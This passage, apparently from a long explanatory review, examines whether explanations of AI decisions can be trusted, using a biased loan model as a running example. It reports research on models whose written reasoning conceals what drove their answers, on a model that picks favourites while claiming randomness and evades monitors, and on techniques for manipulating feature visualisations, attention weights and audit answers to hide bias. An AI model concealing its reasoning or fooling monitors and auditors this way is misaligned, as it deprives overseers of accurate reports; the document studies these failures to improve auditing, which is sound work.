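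The written reasoning may be a **plausible rationalisation**, meaning that the model arrives at its answer directly from the prompt and then produces reasons that fit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In a rationalisation, the prompt determines the answer without going through the written reasoning, so the reasoning can look sufficient without affecting the answer.

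The opposite loan decisions fit this pattern. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports a similar result. When a model reached opposite conclusions about the same question, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer. A model can both rationalise and lack self-knowledge, since it may still give a convincing cause when it can't identify the real one.

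Training may change what a model writes about its reasoning without changing what it does. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions gender, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer using gender or by still using it without saying so. Davies and Bearman, citing 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues, warn that such penalties pressure models to hide bad intentions while the behaviour continues.

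The hiring studies don't show that this happened to the models they tested. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that training to align models with human preferences changed how they weighed demographics in hiring, but that result concerns their decisions rather than their stated reasons. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers measure faithfulness before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether those stages reduced it.

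In **deliberate concealment**, the model can identify the real influence and produces an account that hides it. The giraffe estimates look suspicious because the reasoning contained both the repeated adjustments and the claims of honesty. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model is "either not self-aware or aware and dishonest", but they can't tell which from their experiment.

Stronger evidence comes from another of their tasks, which asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. Several models tended to choose the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation. Their answers mostly presented the choice as random, even when a summary of the reasoning, which the user did not see, showed that the model had picked its favourite on purpose.

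OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. This is evidence that models can conceal things on request, but it does not show that the hiring models were hiding anything.

The cause affects what a developer could do about the problem. Training might improve the explanations of a model that lacks self-knowledge, but it might also make a model that conceals things better at concealing them. But the woman who receives the explanation reads about her income in all four cases and, like the readers in the earlier experiments, may well find the explanation convincing.

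### When a model needs its written reasoning

The main reply to these results is that most of the tests used easy tasks. A model can decide whether to interview someone without writing anything first, so the reasoning it writes can have no effect on the decision. If a problem is too hard for that, the model has to work through it in the text, where a reader should be able to follow it. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025. Karvonen and Marks similarly suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on demanding tasks than in résumé screening.

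Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for this reply in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They identify two earlier sets of experiments in which the models demonstrably needed their reasoning. In both, monitors that read the reasoning performed perfectly or nearly so. Monitors have also been very good at catching models that cheat on programming tasks.

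Bürger and colleagues then tested whether needing the reasoning is enough. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They used only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer immediately. For each case, they generated at least 1,000 answers with reasoning from the full record and from a record without one attribute, such as the patient's sex. If p is the share of correct answers with the attribute and q the share without it, then at least

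R = (p − q) / p

of the correct answers depended on the attribute. The score for the reasoning is the share of correct answers whose reasoning openly uses the attribute, divided by R, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it. R is then 0.2, so at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on sex. If the reasoning uses sex in only 2% of the correct answers, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1.

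In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either one openly. Repeating the patient's details at the start didn't count as using them. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible diagnoses, the reasoning also left out much of the influence of age and sex.

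Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the model had worked through the laboratory values in the text and taken account of the patient's sex only at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point at which its answer had settled. They then added the patient's sex to the record, left the reasoning unchanged, and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect of sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked by changing the course of the reasoning, without appearing in it.

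Using a patient's sex in a medical diagnosis is reasonable, so these results show incomplete reporting rather than discrimination. The experiments covered only fairly small models, with up to 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues still expect reasoning to become informative when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the influence.

This more limited reply may well hold for a complicated plan to cheat. But it gives little reassurance about a model that favours one gender, because a preference of a few percentage points doesn't require a plan. Such a preference can affect how seriously the model treats a debt or a gap in a résumé without the written steps ever mentioning gender.

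Models also need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete far more tasks without writing out its reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models could. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as readable and informative, but has found the model harder to monitor than its predecessors.

### Training models to explain themselves

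If models lack self-knowledge, developers might be able to teach it. Li and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about their own computations, using experiments to determine the correct answers rather than people's opinions about what sounded right.

In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. A trained copy of the model had to predict whether it would change, and to what. In a second task, while the model completed "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its internal values with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, for instance to "Italy". The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct on new examples.

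| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a very large difference. Qwen3-8B also learned to predict its own behaviour better than Llama learned to predict it, which suggests that Qwen3-8B could use information about itself that another model lacks. Li and colleagues call this "privileged access", and they found it again in a third task, in which models described what kinds of text activate particular features inside a network. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 described the 8-billion-parameter version's features less well than the smaller model did.

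These questions are narrow, and researchers can check the answers. The trained copy also explains the original model rather than itself, because training changes the copy. A bank using this method would have to make its decisions with the original model and use the copy to explain them.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a much wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent look for odd responses to real users' prompts and run experiments to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that used the names "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent replaced those names with "a" and "b".

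The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Their predictions improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on hint tests left out of the training. This is encouraging because earlier training often worked only on the kind of test it had used. Karvonen and colleagues cite one method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

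However, they found no privileged access. A second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. The tasks differed from those of Li and colleagues, so a model may have useful information about some of its computations but not others. For computations where it has none, an auditor gains nothing by asking the bank's model instead of an independent one.

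Training models to give full explanations worked less well than training them to make yes-or-no predictions. The larger of two models improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer, but the smaller one didn't improve. The researchers also gave the models' explanations of other behaviour to separate models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

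Training a model to explain its answers accurately also depends on accurate training data. Both teams used the results of real experiments, but a developer could use the same method to train a model to give false answers, such as "no" whenever someone asks whether gender mattered. Li and colleagues warn that trained explanations could lead people to trust a model too much, and want users to check them against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high.

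## Does looking at a network's inner units remove the problem?

Researchers traced the computation inside a language model and discovered that its explanation of how it did addition was wrong. An auditor with access to the weights could try to check the bank's model the same way, instead of relying on explanations built from inputs and outputs, but would still have to work out what each inner part does. The usual methods for this have weaknesses much like those of LIME and gradients.

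### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A unit is a small part of a network that produces a number, its activation, for each input. Feature visualisation generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation most. For a unit that responds to feathers, the result might be a picture full of feathery patterns.

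Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how the units behave on real photographs. Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for natural pictures and 0 for synthetic ones. The unit that the auditor examines, A, computes

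A = ReLU(D − k · E) + ReLU(F − k · (1 − E)),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut.

Slack and colleagues used the same kind of switch against LIME and SHAP. The switch works on visualisations because they look artificial at every step, from the first noise to the finished picture. The classifier that detects this was right about 99.49% of new pictures. Geirhos and colleagues could make units swap visualisations or show the Mona Lisa. When they falsified the visualisation of every unit in a network's last layer, its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

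Their second method doesn't need a classifier. Visualisations usually push activations far above the levels photographs produce, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until an activation exceeds those levels. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

An auditor who inspected the architecture might notice these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided them by retraining only the existing weights. The developer needs to know roughly where the visualisation program starts. Training then makes the unit's gradient point towards a chosen picture along the whole route from the starting noise to that picture. A second term in the loss keeps activations on real pictures close to their original values. The two aims conflict very little because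 the route runs through unrealistic pictures, where real data don't constrain the network's behaviour. Real data leave gradient explanations unconstrained in the same way.

In one network, this made the visualisation for "wolf spider" resemble a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Bareeva and colleagues also built a weapon detector with a planted fault that made it label every assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, a visualisation of the detector's internal assault-rifle feature showed a rifle, so an auditor who traced the "no weapon" answers to this feature could have found the fault. Afterwards, the visualisation showed a penguin. The feature still distinguished assault rifles from other pictures perfectly, and the detector still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

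Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among 16 networks of different sizes, the attack lowered the smallest network's accuracy by 51 percentage points and the largest's by about 2.

A simple defence is to look at the real pictures that activate the unit most. For the assault-rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 stayed the same after the manipulation, and none showed the penguin species. This check requires suitable pictures, since an auditor whose collection contained no rifles wouldn't learn what the feature detects. Geirhos and colleagues also cite evidence that developers can manipulate which real pictures activate a unit most.

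### Limits without tampering

Visualisations can mislead even when nobody has altered the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that visualisations and photographs of the same class produced in each layer of an ordinary image network. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The researchers conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

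They also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a unit's extremes. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on income, with a minimum of 0 at £20,000 and a maximum of 1 at £80,000. The activation might stay near 0 until £79,000, or it might jump to nearly 1 at £21,000. An auditor who guesses 0.5 for the activation at £50,000 will be wrong by at most 0.5, and no other guess can guarantee a smaller error.

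The theorem extends this to neural networks in general, even when the auditor knows the exact images that produce the lowest and highest activations. Those extremes are enough if the activation is a straight-line function of a single input, but an auditor who already knew that would have little need for a visualisation. Like the theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients, this is a worst-case result, so visualisations may still be informative about many real units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

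### Attention weights

Many text models have an attention step, which combines the words of a text into a weighted average. The weights add up to 1, so people often read them as each word's share of the decision. An auditor could highlight the words with the largest weights and check whether "she" or "Mr" is among them.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to pass this check by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

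penalty = −λ · ln(1 − a).

Here a is the total weight on a list of forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when those words have half the weight and 0.01 when they have 1% of it.

One task, which Wang and colleagues also used, was to tell from a biography whether a person is a surgeon or a physician. The table shows the results with λ = 0.1.

| Model | Attention on gender words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy of a model trained without gender words |
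| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model (word vectors and attention) | 51.4%, 4.6% | 96.3%, 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Recurrent network | 50.3%, 0.08% | 96.4%, 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT | 13.9%, 0.01% | 97.2%, 97.2% | 95.0% |

The manipulated models probably still used gender, because models that were given no gender words were less accurate. A second task gives clearer evidence, because its labels depended entirely on pronouns. A manipulated recurrent network put practically no attention on the pronouns and still got every answer right, while one trained without pronouns was right 63% of the time. In a third task, judging film reviews, the method lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 77% to 61%.

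Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models kept using the forbidden words. In a recurrent network, each word's vector contains information from its neighbours, so the vector for the word after "she" can encode the gender. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, the network still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. The simple model can't mix words like this, so it learned longer vectors for the forbidden words. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much to the average as 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

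Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with the original attention weights and for none with the manipulated ones. They also rated, from 1 to 4, whether the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The average was 3.00 for the original weights and 2.67 for the manipulated ones, a difference equivalent to one student giving a rating one point lower.

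### Labels for features in language models

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Another language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most and writes a short label for the feature. A bank could use these labels to claim that features about income and debt were active during a decision and that none about gender were.

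Labels often fail to identify a particular feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, "she" for ten and "he" for nine. The standard way to score a label is to test whether it predicts when its feature is active. "Plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features, so a high score doesn't show that the label distinguishes one feature from the others.

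An inactive feature doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes how a general feature such as "math" can stay inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Similarly, a "gender" feature might stay inactive while a feature for women's colleges is active.

Some features respond to superficial cues rather than to what their labels describe. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues studied features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features became more active when the researchers inserted a few words typical of reasoning into text without reasoning. A language model then searched for counterexamples to the "reasoning" label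 for 248 of the remaining features. All 248 responded to some text without reasoning and failed to respond to some paraphrases of real reasoning. The test was strict, since a label can be useful despite exceptions. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning may be spread over many features.

Labels can also score highly without much learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) froze parts of its autoencoders at random values, and the labels still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the language model itself and in many settings found scores similar to those for a trained model.

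The set of active features can change a lot even when the text barely does. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for one-word changes that would disrupt this set. The most effective changes left only 20% to 30% of the most active features unchanged. Yet simple classifiers that read the language model's own activations still recognised the text's general topic or tone almost as often as before. Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym changed about 30% of the most active features, but didn't switch on or off the particular features that the researchers tracked.

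Nobody had altered the language model in these experiments to make its labels misleading. But McCann notes that nearly identical training runs can produce different sets of features, which would give a bank some choice over what to show. Better labelling may reduce the problem. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents propose competing labels and test them on specially written prompts. These labels were better than ones written in a single attempt.

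### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

In a causal test, a researcher changes part of a network and records what happens to the output. In ablation, the researcher switches the part off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a part's activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output shifts toward the first.

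Suppose the bank's network gives the woman on £30,000 a score of 30 and the man with the same income a score of 50. The auditor copies the activity of one part of the network from his run into hers, and her score rises to 46. The copied activity transfers (46 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.8 of the difference between their scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two related measures. If switching the part off shrinks the bonus for men from 20 points to 5, the part's necessity is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If the bonus is 14 points when only this part is active, its sufficiency is 14/20 = 0.7.

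Such tests would expose the fooling circuit. On photographs of feathers, switching off F stops A from responding, while switching off D changes nothing, whatever the visualisation shows.

But a part can influence the output and still seem unnecessary. If two parts both encode the applicant's gender and either is enough to trigger the bonus, switching off only one has no effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of redundancy, which a developer could also build in deliberately.

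A test can also create an influence that the network doesn't normally have. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, a layer contains two numbers. The first is 1 for men and −1 for women, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the loan score but is 0 for every real applicant. An auditor suspects that the sum of the two numbers encodes gender, and raises both equally until a woman's sum matches a man's. Her sum has to go from −1 to 1, so each number rises by 1. The second number is now 1, so her score changes. The auditor would wrongly conclude that this part of the model normally uses gender. The mistake arises because the patched layer contains a combination of numbers that no real applicant produces.

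The result also depends on the cases tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a causal score is an average over the chosen inputs, parts and interventions. In the original loan table, a test on women who earn at least £50,000 would find that gender has no effect on the decision. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reports that the choice of prompts and the measure of behaviour can change the result too. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the share of inputs on which a part has a meaningful effect, repeating the test on paraphrased inputs, and comparing the part with random parts of the same size.

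Even when editing a feature changes a model's behaviour as intended, the feature's label may still be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing autoencoder features changes the intended behaviour and little else. Autoencoders with frozen random parts scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

*From Approximation to Emergence* considers the evidence strong when several results agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds for new examples. Such results can make a good case that a particular part gives men an advantage, but the bank's claim that no part of the model uses gender is much harder to support. Activation patching relies on the assumption that the tested parts cover every causal pathway, according to *Position* (2026), and researchers often leave this assumption unstated. Switching an applicant's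 gender in the input tests all the pathways from that input at once, but only for the applicants tried.

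## Can an auditor detect or rule out manipulation?

Switching an applicant's gender and rerunning the model is a good test only if the answers come from the model that decides real applications. An auditor who reaches the model through the bank's interface can't be sure of this. How much an auditor can detect depends on their access, which ranges from one explanation sent to one applicant to the model's weights and records of its past decisions.

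### One explanation from a remote model

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote model to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them that their shoes are wrong. A person who is turned away can check that they are wearing those shoes and were refused entry, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people with the same shoes.

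A provider can do the same with a model. It first makes the discriminatory decision, then builds a second model that uses only acceptable features and gives the same answer for this one applicant. It explains the second model instead of the first. Such a model always exists. Each model that refuses the applicant has an opposite that approves her, so half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only acceptable features give the answer the provider needs.

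If the real model is a decision tree, the provider can build the second model by pruning it, deleting every question about a forbidden feature and keeping the branch that the applicant would have followed. In the loan example, the tree checks the applicant's gender, then compares a woman's income with £45,000 and a man's with £25,000. The woman on £30,000 would be told that the bank requires £45,000, and the man on the same income that it requires £25,000. Each explanation fits the case it came with, so nobody who sees only one can tell that gender mattered.

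The two applicants would detect the manipulation if they compared letters. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they have the same acceptable features but different decisions. A model has at least one such pair if it uses a forbidden feature, and none if it doesn't. Finding a pair therefore proves that the model discriminates, but failing to find one doesn't rule out discrimination until the auditor has tried every possible input.

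To estimate how long a search would take, they trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, status as a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and personal status. They took 50 people and gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49. Swapping all four features changed the decision in 4.25% of tests, and swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. At these rates, an auditor needs about 107 tests for a 99% chance of finding a pair in the first case and about 1,700 in the second. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but these are the numbers for a 99.9% chance.)

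The search takes so long partly because these networks made little use of sex. In the loan example, switching gender changes the decision for two of the ten applicants, so 21 random tests would give a 99% chance of finding a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a provider can block users who send too many queries.

### Different answers for the auditor

These tests also rely on the company answering test applications the way it answers real ones. Auditors often have to announce an audit, so a company may know which queries to answer differently. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied a company that keeps an unfair model for its customers and sends the auditor altered answers. They assumed the worst case, in which the company receives all the auditor's queries at once and recognises every one.

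The company's best approach is to change as few answers as possible. For the ten loan applicants, it only has to tell the auditor that it approved the woman on £30,000 to make the parity gap disappear. Finding the smallest change is the same problem that developers solve when they repair an unfair model, so a company can cheat with standard fairness software.

An auditor who sees only these answers needs some idea of how an honest company would answer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this a prior and prove that it gives no protection if the company knows it, because the company can then choose answers that are both fair and plausible. The proof assumes only that some fair model would look plausible to the auditor. The auditor therefore can't rely on a public dataset for this prior, since the company can download it too.

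A private prior is more useful. The auditor secretly collects cases with known correct outcomes and becomes suspicious if the company's answers contain too many errors. But honest models also make errors. If honest models for some task are wrong in 10% to 20% of cases, the auditor has to tolerate an error rate of 20%. A company whose model is wrong in 12% of cases can then alter 8% of its answers, even if every alteration adds an error. With two groups of equal size, that is enough to hide a gap of 0.08 / 0.5, or 16 percentage points, by the same inequality that limits what a surrogate can hide.

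Detection also depends on the true outcomes. If these show no gap between the groups, altered answers without a gap look natural, and the auditor cannot detect the alteration.

The experiments used celebrity photographs, where models predicted attributes such as smiling, and US census data, where models predicted whether a person had a job. The researchers compared the approval rates of men and women in the photographs, and of white people and everyone else in the census data. Before any detection threshold was applied, the company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, nearly all of the unfairness in most of its models.

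They then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model for each task and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. As the audit grew, the amount the company could hide fell to zero for smiling, but it stayed above zero at every audit size for the other photograph attribute and both types of census model. Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and altered answers stand out. Whether someone will repay a loan is much harder to predict, which suggests a bank would have more room to cheat.

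### A new model after the audit

A company can also answer the audit honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much manipulation this allows. In their setting, the auditor chooses up to B cases from a dataset and records the model's decisions. The company then deploys a new model, which must repeat those decisions but can treat all other cases differently.

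Two kinds of change widen the parity gap. The company can approve people in the favoured group whom the old model refused, and it can refuse people in the other group whom the old model approved. Let N be the total number of people to whom one of these changes could apply, and let s_max be the size of the larger group. Even if the auditor picks the cases as well as possible, the company can increase the gap by at least

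(N − B) / s_max,

or by zero if B is larger than N. Each audited case blocks at most one change, so at least N − B changes remain, and each of them moves a group's approval rate by at least 1 / s_max. If the groups are equal in size, the formula gives the exact increase.

Suppose a bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 0.10. It refuses 200 men and approves 250 women, so N is 450. After 100 audited cases, the gap can still grow by (450 − 100) / 500 = 0.70, to a total of 0.80. For example, if the auditor checked 100 of the approved women, the bank could approve every man and refuse the other 400 women.

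To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 450 refused men and approved women. Random sampling is a less efficient way to find them, because only about 45 of 100 randomly picked applicants would be in this group. After those 100 checks, the increase could still be as large as (450 − 45) / 500 = 0.81.

But a sample that contains only refused men and approved women gives a badly distorted picture of the bank's current decisions. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider auditors whose sample has to estimate the current gap to within a tolerance α. If the sample must also contain equal numbers from two groups of size s, the minimum increase becomes

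(N − ½ · B · (1 + t)) / s, where t = current gap + α.

For the same bank with α = 0.05, this is (450 − 57.5) / 500 = 0.785. Requiring the sample to be more representative thus removes most of the advantage of choosing the cases carefully.

These results describe the worst case, in which the company can build any model, including one that memorises the 100 audited answers and discriminates everywhere else. They also assume that the company wants the largest possible gap and that nobody checks again after the audit. A real bank would lose money by lending to every man who applied, and it would soon attract attention if it approved all men and a fifth of women.

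In experiments with ordinary models, the increases were consistently smaller than the theory allows. Verma and colleagues used data on student performance, German Credit and COMPAS to search for the most biased logistic regression or neural network that still agreed with the audited answers. On COMPAS, a logistic regression could change very little once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. Picking cases close to the model's decision threshold worked better than picking them at random, especially for neural networks. A finite audit may therefore be much more useful if the company must use a simple type of model and keep to it afterwards.

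### A second source of decisions

If a company alters its answers to the auditor or later replaces its model, those answers will differ from the decisions that customers receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) propose in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that auditors also collect some of these decisions, for example by scraping the public interface, and compare the two sources.

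In one simulation, a platform had to meet the 80% rule. Its real model, a logistic regression trained on Adult Income, approved women only 0.24 times as often as men. When the platform changed 32% of women's refusals to approvals in its answers to the auditor, the measured ratio reached 0.8. An auditor with only those answers would have passed the platform, and asking more questions through the same interface would not have helped.

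The sources are hard to compare because they rarely contain the same information. The interface for auditors might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only names. The auditor then has to guess gender from the name, and a wrong guess can look like an altered answer. In the experiments, a rule based on the last letter of a French first name (a, e or i for women, for example) was right 94.2% of the time.

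Let p be the accuracy of this matching and γ the share of the checked answers that the platform has altered. An honest platform produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − p, and a dishonest one at a rate of

γ · p + (1 − γ) · (1 − p).

The difference between the two rates is γ · (2p − 1). If matching is perfect (p = 1), every altered answer shows up as a mismatch, but if it is right only half the time (p = 1/2), the difference is zero and the two platforms look the same.

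If p is 0.942 and the auditor checks 127 answers, an honest platform will produce about 7 mismatches on average and more than 12 less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore treat 13 or more as evidence of manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detecting their simulated platform with 127 checks out of 750 queries, and practically 100% with about 340 checks. The 70% figure is surprisingly low, because if the platform had altered 32% of the checked answers, the formula would give about 43 mismatches, far above the threshold. Perhaps the altered answers were a smaller share of those checked, since the platform changed only women's refusals.

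The limit of 5% on false accusations holds only if the auditor knows how accurate the matching is. The rule for French names may be much less accurate in another country, where an honest platform would then produce enough mismatches to look guilty. The auditor also can't take the accuracy figure from the platform. If the platform claimed that the matching was only 66% accurate, 43 mismatches in 127 checks would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform can always hide its manipulation in this way if it controls the figure, so they want auditors to estimate accuracy from outside sources such as a census.

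The platform must also be unable to tell the auditor from its ordinary users. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their internet addresses and imitating normal behaviour.

A bank's loan decisions don't appear on a public page, so its auditor would probably have to collect letters from applicants.

### Altered audit samples

Sometimes the auditor doesn't query the model and instead receives a sample of records and decisions from the company. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could prepare a sample that meets the 80% rule when its full dataset does not. In the paper's setting, a supervisory authority can later demand the full dataset and test whether the sample could be a random draw from it. This resembles the check on SHAP's background data, except that the authority compares complete records as well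 as the model's outputs.

They tried four ways of preparing the sample:

- Reweighting changes each real record's chance of selection, by as little as possible.
- The gradient method changes people's features step by step until the model's decisions about them change.
- Replacement leaves the other features alone and changes the recorded gender or decision.
- Matching replaces some records with copies of other real records, choosing the swaps that improve the ratio most for the smallest change.

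The authority had seven statistical tests. Two used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, two used the Wasserstein distance, and two used a related measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In each pair, one test used complete records and the other used only the sensitive feature and the decision. The seventh was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the decisions.

The tests detected the gradient method easily. On three of the seven datasets, neither the gradient method nor replacement could improve the ratio at all without being detected, mainly because the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample. This divergence becomes infinite if a sample contains records that don't exist in the full dataset, which is probably why it detects invented records so well. Reweighting and matching use only real records and were much harder to detect.

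The table shows the highest ratio that any method reached in a sample that passed all seven tests. The last two columns are for samples of 10% and 20% of the full dataset.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census: employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| US census: income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
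| US census: mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| US census: public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| US census: travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three datasets, a company could reach the required 0.8 without detection, even with the larger sample. Two of these had true ratios fairly close to 0.8. The third, on bank fraud, had a true ratio of only 0.35, but 1% of its cases had a positive outcome, so changing a few records was enough. On the other four datasets, the company could raise its ratio only part of the way.

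The company had considerable advantages in this experiment because it knew which tests the authority would run, drew 100 samples for each setting and kept the best one that passed. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use larger samples, combine different tests and not let the company choose the records. As with FRAUD-Detect, the test for fairwashed surrogates, an authority that has the full data can compute the ratio directly, so the tests mainly show whether the company tried to deceive the auditor.

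### Proof that the bank ran the explanation correctly

A bank may refuse to show anyone its model or full dataset because they are trade secrets. An auditor can still use cryptography to check some of the bank's claims. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a bank prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly without revealing the model's weights.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. The model's general design is public. LIME's settings, such as the width of the neighbourhood, are either public or part of the commitment.

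For each application, the bank then sends the applicant a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation came from running LIME, with the agreed settings, on the committed model. Such a proof lets the applicant verify this without seeing the private data behind it.

A bank that chose LIME's random numbers could keep trying new ones until it got a convenient explanation. In ExpProof, the bank commits to a secret number in advance and the applicant contributes another. The sum of the two determines the copies LIME generates, so neither side can control the result.

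Proofs of this kind are slow to compute, so Yadav and colleagues prove only that a simple model fits LIME's copies best. Checking this takes much less computation than finding the model. For neural networks and standard LIME, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes per proof on a server with 64 processors. Each proof took up at most 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could verify it in 0.12 seconds.

This would stop the bank from explaining a different model to each applicant, as in the bouncer example, or changing LIME's settings from case to case. But the bank still chooses the model and may choose the settings before it commits to them. It could commit to a wide neighbourhood, which favours income over gender in the loan example, or to a model with the switch that fools LIME. The proof would still be valid, because the bank would have run LIME correctly on a deceptive model.

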